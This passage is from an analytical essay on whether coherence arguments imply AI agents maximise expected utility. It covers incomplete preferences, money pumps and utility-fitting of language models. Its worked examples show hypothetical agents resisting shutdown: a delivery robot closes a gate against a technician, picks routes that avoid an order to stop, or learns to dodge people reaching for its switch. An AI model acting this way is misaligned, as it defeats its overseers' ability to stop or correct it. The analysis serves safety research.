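This is a better argument than the appeal to a theorem, because it describes a process that could make agents care about outcomes. It is also compatible with Shah's objection, which concerns what follows from rationality alone. But an agent can care about both outcomes and actions. For example, a trading program could copy a profit maximiser's next trade whenever that trade is legal, and otherwise make no trade. A utility function that gives 1 to following this policy and 0 to breaking it would describe the program perfectly, yet the program would not make an illegal trade, however large the profit.

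### Grace on the pressure to be consistent

In her AI Impacts reply to Shah, Katja Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent in principle, but argues that what matters is whether it is coherent given what the agent actually wants.

In Grace's example, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a 1-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays 52 dollars a year more than for the first membership and can use the gym less. An observer could invent a utility function that fits all three decisions. But if the program wants its owner to have a good membership and plenty of money, and merely weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change how it weighs them.

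Grace describes three ways this pressure could act. Agents may correct their own preferences, their makers may correct or replace them, and consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones. The corrections would probably be small. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at 10 blue balls and sometimes at 15 is likely to settle on something like 12, rather than start to value twitching. It would then pursue its aims more effectively, because it would waste less effort working against itself.

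The strength of this pressure is unknown. People still make inconsistent choices in Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years, although Grace notes that computers have quickly done some things that took humans that long. The pressure may also have no effect on a system without preferences. Shah accepts the argument as a reason to expect an agent with weak goals to develop strong ones, but not as a reason to expect an intelligent system to have goals at all.

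### Ngo on what a real maximiser would be

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that we know what it means for a real agent to be an expected-utility maximiser. Grace's reply depends on preferences that exist inside the agent, separately from its behaviour. In Grace's example, one couple is happy to sit in their parked car, while a couple in another parked car can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second is more likely to drive off later. Ngo objects that Grace's explanation of what counts as a preference in a single agent still relies on behaviour, because it appeals to the agent's tendency to act in certain ways.

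Ngo compared utility to the health points of characters in computer games. A character dies when its points reach zero, and we could prove theorems about why having more of them is good. Real people also die if they suffer too much damage, but an engineer could not design an artificial liver by trying to maximise its health points. Another commenter replied that a health score could still help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but thought people were using utility to reason about how to design minds, which is more like designing the liver.

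This objection is stronger against a neural network, in which nobody may know where to look for a preference, than against Soar, which records its preferences separately from its choices. One proposed answer is to call a system goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as a maximiser. A robot that only twitches is not goal-directed by this test, because a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" is shorter than one that models the world and a utility function.

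Under a looser version, a system counts as a maximiser if treating it as one is the best way for you to predict it. Shah objects that many people predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop wants something, yet they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. The stricter version avoids this problem, but it relies on the shortest program that predicts the system, and no general method can find that program.

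### Thornley on the missing theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes step 1 of the coherence argument. He claims that no theorem shows that an agent must be representable as an expected-utility maximiser to avoid the risk of pursuing dominated strategies. A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

Thornley goes through the theorems that people cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects axioms to a utility function and does not involve losses. Neither does Leonard Savage's later theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. "Dutch book" arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they concern an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

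Shah answered that every theorem has assumptions and that summaries in plain English often leave some out. That part of the dispute is about wording. Both sides accept that cyclic preferences can lead to losses, and that deriving a utility function from this requires assuming completeness. The remaining question is whether an agent with incomplete preferences must also incur losses.

Thornley distinguishes indifference from a *preferential gap*, in which an agent neither prefers one option nor considers the two equally good. To tell them apart, we improve one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two piles of $10 will prefer whichever pile gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a violin and a family photo album may still be unable to choose when the violin comes with $50.

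A trader could try to exploit this gap:

1. The agent has the violin, and the trader offers the album in exchange. The agent has no preference, so it may accept.
2. The trader offers to return the violin for 50 dollars. The agent has no preference between the album and the violin at that price, so it may accept again.

If it accepts both offers, it ends up with the violin and 50 dollars less. But its preferences never require it to trade, whereas the booking program's did. Thornley suggests that such an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent gave up the violin in the first trade, and the violin minus 50 dollars is worse than the violin, so it refuses the second trade and keeps the album.

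This refusal does not go against any of the agent's preferences. Thornley also shows that the policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. The agent would not take a path if every option on it were worse than something it could have now. To follow the policy, the agent needs to remember what it has turned down.

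No utility function over these goods fits the agent's preferences, because the album would have to be worth the same as both the violin and the violin minus 50 dollars.

### The pizza bargain and missed gains

John Wentworth and David Lorell replied to Thornley in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with incomplete preferences may avoid losses but still miss gains. They imagine choosing pizzas together as one agent that accepts a different pizza only if they both prefer it.

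| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John's utility | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a switch from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose that on 50 evenings David and John have a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy, and on another 50 they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. With the vetoes, they eat 50 mushroom pizzas and 50 anchovy ones, so David's average utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If each gives up one veto, they eat 50 anchovy pizzas and 50 pepperoni ones, and the averages rise to 2.5 and 2. The pair now has a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If offers of pepperoni were twice as common, David could agree to give up his veto only half the time, to keep the number of anchovy pizzas the same.

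Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them, but they acknowledge several weak points. For example, John and David must expect the same offers, and they must plan ahead when they make the bargain even though they ignore the future when they trade. The bargain also relies on averages, so it may not help with a single irreversible choice, such as who gets the only seat in a rescue boat.

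Thornley responds that the missed gains come from the veto rule, not the incomplete preferences. An agent that looks ahead sees that accepting anchovy will let it get pepperoni later, so it makes both trades and still has no general preference between mushroom and anchovy. An agent that can't look ahead doesn't know what it has missed, so it has no reason to change.

A designer who can look ahead might still want to complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but this helps only if the designer knows which opportunities are more likely. Suppose an agent must choose the violin or the album. Half the time, choosing the album would later let it swap the album for the violin plus 50 dollars. The other half, choosing the violin would let it swap the violin for the album plus 50 dollars. If it chooses the violin with probability *p*, it misses a gain with probability

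0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

Giving the agent a firm preference changes *p* but not the result. But Thornley concedes that training might push agents towards complete preferences when some opportunities are more common than others.

### Proofs that incomplete preferences can be safe

Thornley's position also has formal support. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) argues that rationality does not require complete preferences and proposes a rule for choosing without them. The agent discards every option that is worse than another, and then any option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen extends the rule from single options to whole plans and proves that an agent using the extended rule neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain, even in many situations that involve chance.

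One worry is that such an agent's past choices could restrict it more and more, until it behaved as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this *trammelling* and gives the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat hay, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water. An agent that meets options it had never thought of may fill some of the gaps in its preferences. Petersen proves that some gaps always remain in such cases, at least when chance plays no part.

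Critics reply that this only moves the problem to the start, when the agent chooses a plan. An agent following a plan can indeed look as though it has a firm preference, but no utility function over hay and water would have predicted which one the mule went to.

Another reply is that for a capable agent with incomplete preferences, we can usually describe an equally capable one with complete preferences and a simpler design. If training favours simple designs, it might produce agents with complete preferences even though incomplete preferences don't expose an agent to losses.

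Thornley has a practical reason to defend such agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains Thornley's theorem about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or stop others from pressing it. The theorem's six assumptions include transitive preferences and indifference to whether the agent has tampered with the button. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it, while an agent with the opposite preference will press it. Thornley proposes giving the agent a preferential gap between the button being pressed and staying unpressed, so that it has no reason to press the button or to prevent others from pressing it.

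Thorstad doubts that the theorem shows how hard it would be to shut down a dangerous agent, and argues that the technical remedies greatly reduce performance. He thinks we need to know more about why and how far agents resist being shut down before we can judge whether that loss is justified. He also points out that an agent's preferences can depend on what people ask of it. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up, but drops it when asked.

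### From possible losses to actual change

The coherence argument treats three separate claims as one: that someone could exploit an inconsistent agent, that someone will, and that the agent will change as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence. In a 2023 analysis of whether AI will avoid exploitation, the philosopher Adam Bales gives reasons to doubt all three.

An agent is exploitable only if some series of offers would leave it worse off by its own standards. Bales finds no such series for violations of the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, whether the risk is 10 per cent or one in a billion. The penny buys the agent a little safety, so its loss is not certain, even if paying seems excessive. Bales is less sceptical than Thornley about the money pump for completeness, and suspects that it works if we only want to predict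 how an AI will behave.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve language models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive, so a trader would find few cycles to exploit. But moving an option within the menu, or adding a third option that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. A trader might exploit this by presenting the same two options in different ways. This would work mainly when the model was close to indifferent and so would probably pay little to switch.

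An agent will be exploited only if some person or program knows its preferences, controls something it wants and can profit from the trades. Bales notes that company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y from best to worst, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies with such boards survive in competitive markets, so either these cycles usually do little harm or the advantages of voting outweigh the harm.

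A swindler would often find it easier to give an AI false information than to use a money pump, and satisfying every expected-utility axiom does not protect the AI from false information. We could use records of actual trading to determine how often agents lose money to money pumps, but only if we could separate those losses from losses due to fraud and ordinary mistakes.

Even repeated losses do not guarantee that an agent's preferences will change. Buchanan and Foster point out that when a model acts on someone's behalf, a money pump takes that person's wealth. The person may therefore have a stronger reason than the model to correct the problem. But to make the model's preferences consistent, whoever corrects the problem must trace the loss to those preferences and choose a remedy that changes them, and easier remedies exist. For example, the booking program could refuse to return to any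 room it has already given up, which would stop the pump after two trades but leave the program's cyclic preferences unchanged.

Consistency also has drawbacks. Exact expected-utility maximisation takes an impractical amount of computation if an agent describes the world in fine detail, and Bales suggests that computation might be better used for, say, understanding the stock market. An AI with cyclic preferences also might not prefer a consistent successor. If the booking program's successor kept its other preferences but ranked the sea view above the central room, it would pay to move from the central room to the sea view, which the original program considers worse. Bales also cites evidence that many animals satisfy the axioms better than humans do, so greater intelligence need not bring greater consistency.

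Training can make an agent's preferences complete even if no one has exploited the agent. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual way of collecting human judgements for training AI, in which people must choose between two answers and cannot call them incomparable. A model trained on such data might have complete preferences because of how the questions were asked. Researchers could test whether avoidable losses make agents consistent by training similar agents with and without such losses and comparing their choices in unfamiliar situations.

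Bales still expects some pressure towards expected-utility maximisation, mainly in situations that an AI faces often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. An agent that trades every day might become very consistent about prices but keep gaps and cycles in its preferences about things that nobody trades.

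## Applying the risk arguments to classical architectures

An agent without consistent preferences can still have a reason to stay switched on, but it needs unfinished work, some understanding of what the off switch does, and a way to keep people from using it. The classical architectures had only some of these, so we can ask what each would do if somebody tried to turn it off.

### Five conditions for resisting a shutdown

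Instrumental self-preservation means staying on because being off would get in the way of some other goal. An agent is likely to show it if it meets five conditions:

1. *It evaluates outcomes.* It chooses between actions by predicting what will follow, even if it only sorts the predictions into success and failure.
2. *Its goal has no natural end.* There is never a point at which it has finished.
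3. *It models itself and its off switch.* It can represent the fact that it will do nothing more once someone presses the switch.
4. *Its search can find protective steps.* The actions it considers include some that would keep the switch from being pressed.
5. *It can represent and guard its own goals.* It can foresee that a change to its goals would change what it does later, and can act to prevent that.

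An agent that predicts outcomes, understands what the off switch does and can find a way to prevent shutdown may resist it for as long as it has something left to do, which is always the case if its goal has no end. Guarding its goals matters when people want to reprogram the agent, which would leave it running but pursuing a different goal. Having a utility function is not one of the five conditions.

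The table shows how far each architecture meets them.

| | Evaluates outcomes | Goal without an end | Models itself and its switch | Can find protective steps | Represents and guards its goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | In part: compares each result with the target | No: stops when no difference is left | No: its states describe the problem, not the program | Only if its operators include them | Represents goals but has no means of guarding them |
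| Soar | If programmed: look-ahead simulates actions | If programmed: task goals come from knowledge | Not built in, but rules can describe a switch | Yes, if it can simulate the relevant actions | Can represent task goals; guarding them takes extra rules |
| ACT-R | In part: the old formula estimated success; the later one summarises past rewards | If the modeller sets one, though goals can fade | Only through facts and rules that someone supplies | With difficulty: planning is harder than in Soar | Rules can read the goal but not the utilities |
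| PRS | Not by default: events trigger plans | Possible: it allows goals of keeping something true | Represents its own beliefs and goals; a switch only if added | Only if the plan library contains them | Can represent and change goals; guarding them takes an extra plan |
| CLARION | In part: learned values estimate reward | Yes: needs keep returning | Not built in, but it can store facts about a switch | Mainly by trial and error | Goals are open to its rules; the drives behind them mostly are not |

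Most of the entries are conditional because an architecture's behaviour depends heavily on the knowledge that people load into it. No architecture in the table meets all five conditions by default, but a programmer could bring Soar or PRS much closer to meeting them without changing the architecture.

### An order to shut down

A delivery robot is carrying a parcel to a house one minute away. A technician tells it to shut down and starts walking over to press the switch on its back, which they will reach in ten seconds. The robot might obey, carry on driving, or do something to keep the technician away from the switch. Only the last is self-protection, since a robot that carries on may have failed to recognise the order.

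If the robot runs on fixed Soar rules, its response to an order depends on those rules. Laird explains that people have no direct control over a Soar agent and can influence it only through its input, such as words that arrive in working memory. The technician's order is therefore one more fact for rules to match. If one rule proposes *shut down* and another marks it as required whenever a technician asks, the robot stops. Without such rules, the robot keeps driving until the technician reaches it, and it does nothing to stop the technician because it has no rule for that either.

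The robot doesn't compare a future in which it is on with one in which it is off. A programmer could still give it a rule that says "if someone reaches for the switch, drive away". The programmer would have designed this self-protection, as with a smoke alarm that sounds when its battery runs low, and could remove it by deleting the rule.

### Soar with look-ahead

Now suppose the programmer leaves out any rule that ranks obeying against delivering, and adds a rule that gives the robot a new parcel after each delivery. The order produces a tie, so Soar opens a substate and simulates the options. The robot is about to pass through a gate, which it knows how to close.

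| Operator simulated | Predicted result | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| *shut down* | the robot is off and the parcel undelivered | reject |
| *keep driving* | the technician presses the switch after ten seconds, and the parcel is undelivered | reject |
| *close the gate* | the technician can't reach the robot, which delivers the parcel | best |

The robot closes the gate to keep the technician out. Its success test is whether the current parcel arrives, and there is always a current parcel, so being switched off would always interfere with a delivery. If it had only one parcel to deliver, it would still have closed the gate, but it would have had no reason to resist being switched off a minute later, once the parcel had arrived.

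We could describe this choice with a utility function that gives 1 to a delivered parcel and 0 to an undelivered one, but the robot stores no such function and does not behave like a careful maximiser of it. It takes the first option that it predicts will succeed. If it had first simulated asking the technician for another minute, and predicted that the technician would agree, it would have asked. Whether it does something alarming therefore depends partly on the order in which it considers its options.

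Learning could make matters worse. When the substate ends, Soar may store a rule that rejects *shut down* whenever a parcel is undelivered, and next time the robot would refuse without simulating anything. The rule would test only what the simulation tested, so if the simulation didn't include who gave the order and why, the robot would also refuse a firefighter's order.

Restoring the rule that makes *shut down* required works only once the technician has given the order, and the robot also makes decisions before then. Suppose it is choosing between two routes and predicts that on one of them it will meet the technician, receive the order and stop. The simulated delivery fails on that route, so the robot takes the other. It has avoided receiving the order, although it has not disobeyed any order it was given. To prevent this, the programmer would have to make the success test accept a delivery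 that a person called off.

### A protective subgoal from means-ends analysis

GPS's method would produce the same kind of behaviour with an even simpler mechanism if the programmers gave it a street-driving problem instead of a logic problem, and specified that *drive* can be applied only if the robot will stay on until it arrives.

1. The top goal is to get the parcel to the house. The difference is one of place.
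2. The table of connections lists *drive* for differences of place, so GPS tries to apply it.
3. The technician is about to press the switch, so the condition for *drive* does not hold. GPS sets up a subgoal of removing this obstacle.
4. For the difference "someone can reach the switch", the table lists *close the gate*. GPS applies it.
5. The condition for *drive* now holds, and GPS returns to the delivery.

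Staying on has become a subgoal, though nobody listed it as a goal and the program assigns no value to any outcome. This requires only a persistent goal, an operator that depends on the robot being on, and a known way to meet that condition.

The real GPS was a long way from this. It compared the present state with the desired one, and since the robot is already on, it would have found nothing to fix. Somebody would have to add the switch, the gate and a forecast to its description of the present. It would also stop after the first delivery unless something kept supplying new goals. These are gaps in the program's information about the world and in the tasks people gave it. Its method has no step for treating a person differently from any other obstacle.

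### ACT-R and the habit of avoiding people

Under ACT-R's old formula, PG − C, the robot would probably ignore the order. Say the delivery is worth 20, and the rule for driving on has a 0.9 chance of success at a cost of 5, so its utility is 13. A rule for stopping has no chance of delivering the parcel and costs 1, so its utility is −1. If the order instead causes some rule to replace the current goal with "be off", the utilities change to −5 for driving on and roughly 19 for stopping, and the robot stops. The formula does nothing to prevent this replacement, because it doesn't compare the old goal with the new one.

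The later version of ACT-R learns utilities from reward, and here a robot could come to avoid the switch without knowing that it exists. Imagine two rules for when someone is in the way: *wait*, with a utility of 5, and *go round*, with a utility of 4. The robot waits, and the technician switches it off, checks it and switches it on again. It then delivers the parcel and receives a reward of 10, but 30 seconds have passed since it chose to wait. If the clock kept running while the robot was off, the effective reward is −20. With a learning rate of 0.2, the utility of *wait* becomes

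5 + 0.2 × (−20 − 5) = 0.

The next time a technician approaches, *go round* has the higher utility. If the parcel arrives four seconds later, the effective reward is 6 and the utility of *go round* rises to 4.4. After one interruption, the robot has started to form a habit of avoiding people who come to switch it off.

This is not instrumental self-preservation as the five conditions define it, because the robot predicts nothing and would go round people just as readily without a parcel. It also wouldn't work out that it could close a gate. But the distinction may not matter to the technician. The remedy is to change the reward. If the robot receives 10 points one second after it chooses to wait for the technician, the utility of *wait* rises from 5 to 5.8.

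An ACT-R robot would have to plan in order to work out a new way of protecting itself, and Laird notes that planning and reasoning about one's own reasoning are harder to achieve in ACT-R than in Soar. ACT-R's small working memory forces it to keep storing intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieving them. A modeller could still write the necessary rules.

### PRS and the request that has to wait

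In PRS, the shutdown order is an event that may trigger a plan. Georgeff and Ingrand (1989), in *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System*, write that by default the system carries out a new intention before its existing ones. If the library contains a plan for shutting down, the robot suspends the delivery and switches itself off.

Programmers can override this default with *metalevel plans*, which are plans about the system's own goals and intentions. For example, if the version of PRS that handled faults in the space shuttle's thrusters received a request for a pressure reading while it was checking a suspect sensor, it finished the check first, and might tell the person who had asked about the delay. A delivery robot with the same policy, if told to shut down during a delivery, would deliver the parcel and then shut down. The delay would result only from a rule about which task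 comes first, though it could look like resistance to a technician.

PRS tries each applicable plan for a goal once and drops the goal if they all fail, unless a metalevel plan intervenes. If the technician blocks the street and the plan library has two other routes, the robot tries both and gives up if neither works. This makes the robot easier to stop, although Georgeff and Ingrand chose the rule for a different reason. An agent can rarely prove that a goal is impossible, so one that kept retrying could go on forever.

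PRS comes closer than the other architectures to representing its own goals. In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) describe a database in which the system can record what its current goals are, and plans that can modify those goals. They tested PRS on a robot called Flakey, in a scenario where it assists an astronaut on a space station. On its way to fetch a wrench, the robot detects a warning light, treats the fault as more important, deals with it and then goes back for the wrench.

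Georgeff and Lansky thought that an autonomous system's survival might depend on its ability to change its goals. Omohundro, by contrast, predicted that agents will protect their goals from change. The two claims are compatible if the wrench and the warning light both serve some deeper goal, such as keeping the station safe. But PRS doesn't require a deeper goal. An event can give it a new top-level goal that serves no other goal, and PRS then has no fixed standard for judging the change to be bad. A programmer could write a metalevel plan that blocks any attempt to delete a particular goal, and PRS would then protect that goal because of the plan.

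### CLARION and a fear of the technician

Of the five architectures, only CLARION includes self-protection in its standard design. Wilson and colleagues list avoiding physical danger among the hard-wired drives and give it a sample strength of 0.98 × stimulus × certainty. They also list a drive towards deference. The robot's response to the order depends on which drives the order activates.

Suppose the robot has three goals, each serving one drive: *deliver* serves achievement, *obey* serves deference, and *get away* serves the danger drive. With the sample settings, a stimulus of 0.9 and a deficit of 0.8 give the achievement drive a strength of 0.40 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.10, or about 0.39. *Deliver* is the current goal, so it gets a bonus of, say, 0.1, for a total of 0.49. The order raises deference to 0.55. If the robot sees nothing dangerous in the technician, *obey* is the strongest goal and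 the robot shuts down. If it perceives the approaching technician as a threat, with a stimulus of 0.7 and a certainty of 0.9, the danger drive reaches 0.62 and the robot chooses *get away*.

The CLARION robot would run away just as fast after delivering the parcel, because its danger drive doesn't depend on having work to do. The Soar robot with a single parcel would stop resisting once it had made the delivery. We can therefore tell a built-in drive from an instrumental goal by checking whether the agent still resists after finishing its task. A designer can deal with the CLARION robot more directly, by lowering the gain on the drive or by making sure that technicians don't count as threats. An instrumental goal has no such setting, because the agent derives it afresh from whatever else it is trying to do.

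### Were these systems harmless only because they were weak?

A defender of the risk arguments can accept all of this and reply that it proves little. The classical systems ran on hand-written knowledge, mostly did narrow tasks, and represented almost nothing about themselves. A system that has no representation of its off switch won't try to prevent people from using it, whatever its control structure.

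Laird's own assessment of Soar supports much of this reply. It lists capabilities that a humanlike agent should have, many of them from a list Newell published in 1990, and rates Soar on fifteen. "Yes" means that Soar agents achieve the capability to a significant extent, "partial" that some have shown aspects of it, and "no" that none has.

| Rating | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Yes (8) | flexible behaviour; goal-directed behaviour; acting in real time; coping with rich environments; symbolic reasoning; visual and spatial reasoning; using diverse knowledge; reasoning about the past and future |
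| Partial (5) | language; learning from experience; autonomy within a social community; reasoning about its own reasoning; emotion |
| No (2) | a sense of self; core and common-sense knowledge |

Laird adds that a harsher judge would rate many of these capabilities "partial" at best, and that after forty years of work something essential still seems to be missing. Rosie, a Soar agent that learns delivery tasks and more than sixty games and puzzles from spoken or written instruction, makes little progress without close human guidance.

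An agent would need the two capabilities that Laird rates "no" to work out for itself what a technician with an outstretched hand is about to do. So a Soar agent's having let people turn it off is little evidence that its control structure is safe, because we would expect the same behaviour from an agent that didn't know what was about to happen.

But a Soar agent with "no sense of self" can still predict its own behaviour. Laird means that Soar agents have no explicit representation of themselves to reason about, beyond an ability to determine what they will do, or did, in a given situation. The robot used only that ability when it predicted that it would obey the technician and chose another street. It had to simulate the deliveries stopping, which doesn't require a concept of a self. A programmer could supply that simulation in a few rules, and an agent might learn it. Laird describes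 a project in which Soar agents use their memories of past events to learn what actions do, and then plan by means-ends analysis. A robot with such memories might notice that each time a technician touched its back, its next memory was of being in a workshop with a parcel already late.

The reply also treats ability as a single quantity, but these systems became more able in different ways. TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated military aircraft in the 1990s, had more than 8,000 rules. Georgeff and Ingrand remark that their shuttle system needed little planning once it had a rich enough library of procedures. Adding such rules or procedures makes an agent more competent without making it more likely to look ahead. In Soar it may even make looking ahead less likely, because an agent whose rules settle every choice never reaches an impasse.

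That is less reassuring than it sounds, because rules cover common situations best and an order to shut down in the middle of a task may be rare. An expert Soar agent could use rules for its routine work but deliberate about a shutdown order if its programmers hadn't planned for one. Competence at the job therefore doesn't show how the agent will respond to an attempt to stop it, and somebody has to test that separately.

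### Would greater ability change the control structure?

Omohundro answers the point about weakness by arguing that weak systems will not stay weak. In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, Omohundro (2013) describes how the best design for an agent changes as its computing power grows. The design progresses from direct responses through simple learning, memory of past events, deliberation, reasoning about its own reasoning and self-improvement to full rationality. A weak system may be unable to act fully on its motives, but it will be driven to gain resources and improve itself until it can.

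One objection is that no computer program has motives. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes this point in passing, on the grounds that every AI built so far runs a classical algorithm and so is not a goal-seeking system. The robot at the gate is a counterexample in the relevant sense, because it runs a classical algorithm that searches for ways to deliver the parcel and finds that one of them is to lock somebody out.

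A better objection is that the sequence describes the best design for each level of computing power, and people may not build that design. Soar already has learning from reward, memory of past events, deliberation and some reasoning about its own reasoning, and it uses them side by side without having become an expected-utility maximiser.

Omohundro also expects designers to push in that direction. He gives the example of Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, whose designers would waste missiles or lives if they ignored expected damage. Each interception uses two missiles and costs 100,000 dollars, and many incoming rockets land harmlessly in fields. If a rocket has a 1 per cent chance of doing 5 million dollars' worth of damage, the expected damage is 50,000 dollars, so it makes sense to let the rocket fall. If the chance is 4 per cent, the expected damage is 200,000 dollars, so it makes sense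 to fire.

The example is persuasive for missile defence, where the outcomes are few and someone can assign each a value. But finding the best action is infeasible in general. By Omohundro's formula, the number of steps needed grows as N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ, where *N* is the number of time steps, *S* the number of possible sensations and *A* the number of possible actions. With ten sensations, five actions and ten time steps, the calculation takes about 10¹⁸ steps. Designers must therefore take shortcuts, such as using a set of rules.

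The pressure toward expected utility that Omohundro describes seems to have been real but fairly weak in these architectures. ACT-R moved away from expected utility when it gave up its old formula, but this is weak evidence against his argument because its designers were trying to model people. Soar is the fairer test because its main purpose is to build capable agents. Its designers added learned numeric preferences but ranked them below the symbolic ones.

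Self-modification might shape a system more strongly than its designers do. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, compares it with evolution, citing a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper for hours a day for a month. Evolution had not removed this weakness because the bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. Omohundro argues that a self-improving AI would look for such weaknesses before a situation exposed them.

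Soar and ACT-R seem to block this, because learning can't alter their basic structure and a Soar agent has no access to the code it runs on. But in the talk to AI builders in Memphis, Omohundro predicted that an intelligent system would treat such barriers as problems to solve. It might build another agent to do what it can't do itself, or add a new layer of software on top of the one it can't change.

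A Soar agent could become an explicit maximiser by acquiring rules for calculating expected utilities, while its decision procedure stayed the same. Greater ability could therefore change what controls the robot without changing its control structure, and an inspector who checked only the architecture would miss the change.

The process still has to start with an agent that predicts the effects of changing itself. The robot on fixed rules does not predict these effects, and extra computing power would only let it match its rules faster. If the robot with look-ahead has operators that change its own rules, and it can simulate the effects, then "improve my route planning" may come out as the best next step, just as "close the gate" did. The robot on fixed rules would gain these abilities only if people added them.

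Even an agent that can improve itself may decide not to. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a more capable successor threatens the original AI for the same reasons a capable AI threatens people. In Salib's example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new AI starts dismantling the hardware the first one runs on. Giving the successor an exact copy of the original's goal doesn't necessarily help, because if that goal gives each AI credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the successor is a stronger rival.

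Whether this would restrain the delivery robot depends on how the programmer wrote its success test. If the test is "I have delivered the parcel", a faster successor would take parcels away from the robot, which gives it a reason not to install one. If the test is "the parcel is at the house", the successor's deliveries count too, so the robot can hand over the job and let the technician switch it off. It would still need to be confident that the successor had the same test and would keep it. Salib thinks most AIs able to improve themselves would see this danger before they could solve it. That may hold for agents that think about their successors, but a robot with a fixed rule that says "install any faster version" would follow the rule without considering the danger.

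## Whether language models have utility functions

The delivery robot's programmer can read its success test in the code. Nobody writes such a test for a language model, a neural network trained first to continue text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers have to infer from the model's behaviour whether it has anything like a utility function, and most start by asking it to choose between pairs of outcomes. A utility function usually describes the answers well, but experiments from 2026 suggest that models often don't act to bring about the outcomes they rank highly.

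### How to fit a utility function to answers

In a forced choice, the experimenter describes two states of the world, asks which one the model would prefer, and allows only the answers "A" and "B". Buchanan and Foster found that nine of their twelve models strongly favoured one label even when A and B were the same investment. Experimenters therefore ask each question again with the options swapped and pool the answers, so that a model that answers "A" both times counts as indifferent.

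A *Thurstonian* model turns the answers into numbers. It treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², which leaves room for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the answers.

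Suppose a model chooses a malaria cure over a new library 84 per cent of the time, and the library over a pet parrot 84 per cent of the time. If every variance is 0.5, the square root of the sum of any two is 1, and means of 2, 1 and 0 fit both results, because Φ(1) is about 0.84. The same means predict that the model will choose the cure over the parrot about 98 per cent of the time, which is Φ(2). The researcher left that comparison out of the fit, so it can be used to test the utilities. They predict the choice correctly if the model usually picks the cure. If it usually picks the parrot, its preferences are circular, and no set of means would predict all three choices. *Held-out accuracy* is the share of such unused comparisons that the utilities predict correctly, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

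Forced choices can test whether a model's preferences are transitive, but they are a poor test of whether those preferences are complete, because an agent that must answer "A" or "B" can't report a preferential gap. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) object in *Mind the Gap* that forced choices also mix a model's genuine preferences with other influences on its answer.

### Larger models, tidier rankings

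Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this method to 23 models and 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Larger models also produced fewer cycles. The largest had cycles in less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random answers.

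Larger models also had utilities for lotteries that were closer to the lotteries' expected utilities. This held when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility over the possible candidates.

Mazeika and colleagues then looked for signs that models use these utilities. They asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained simple statistical probes to predict the utilities from a model's internal activity, and for large models the probes did almost as well as the original fit. This is the study's nearest thing to evidence of an explicit maximiser. But a probe can show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to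 choose, and a model that names a painting is still answering a question about which option is better.

Some of the rankings were disturbing. To compare quantities of different goods, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each good *X*:

U_X(N) = a_X · ln(N) + b_X.

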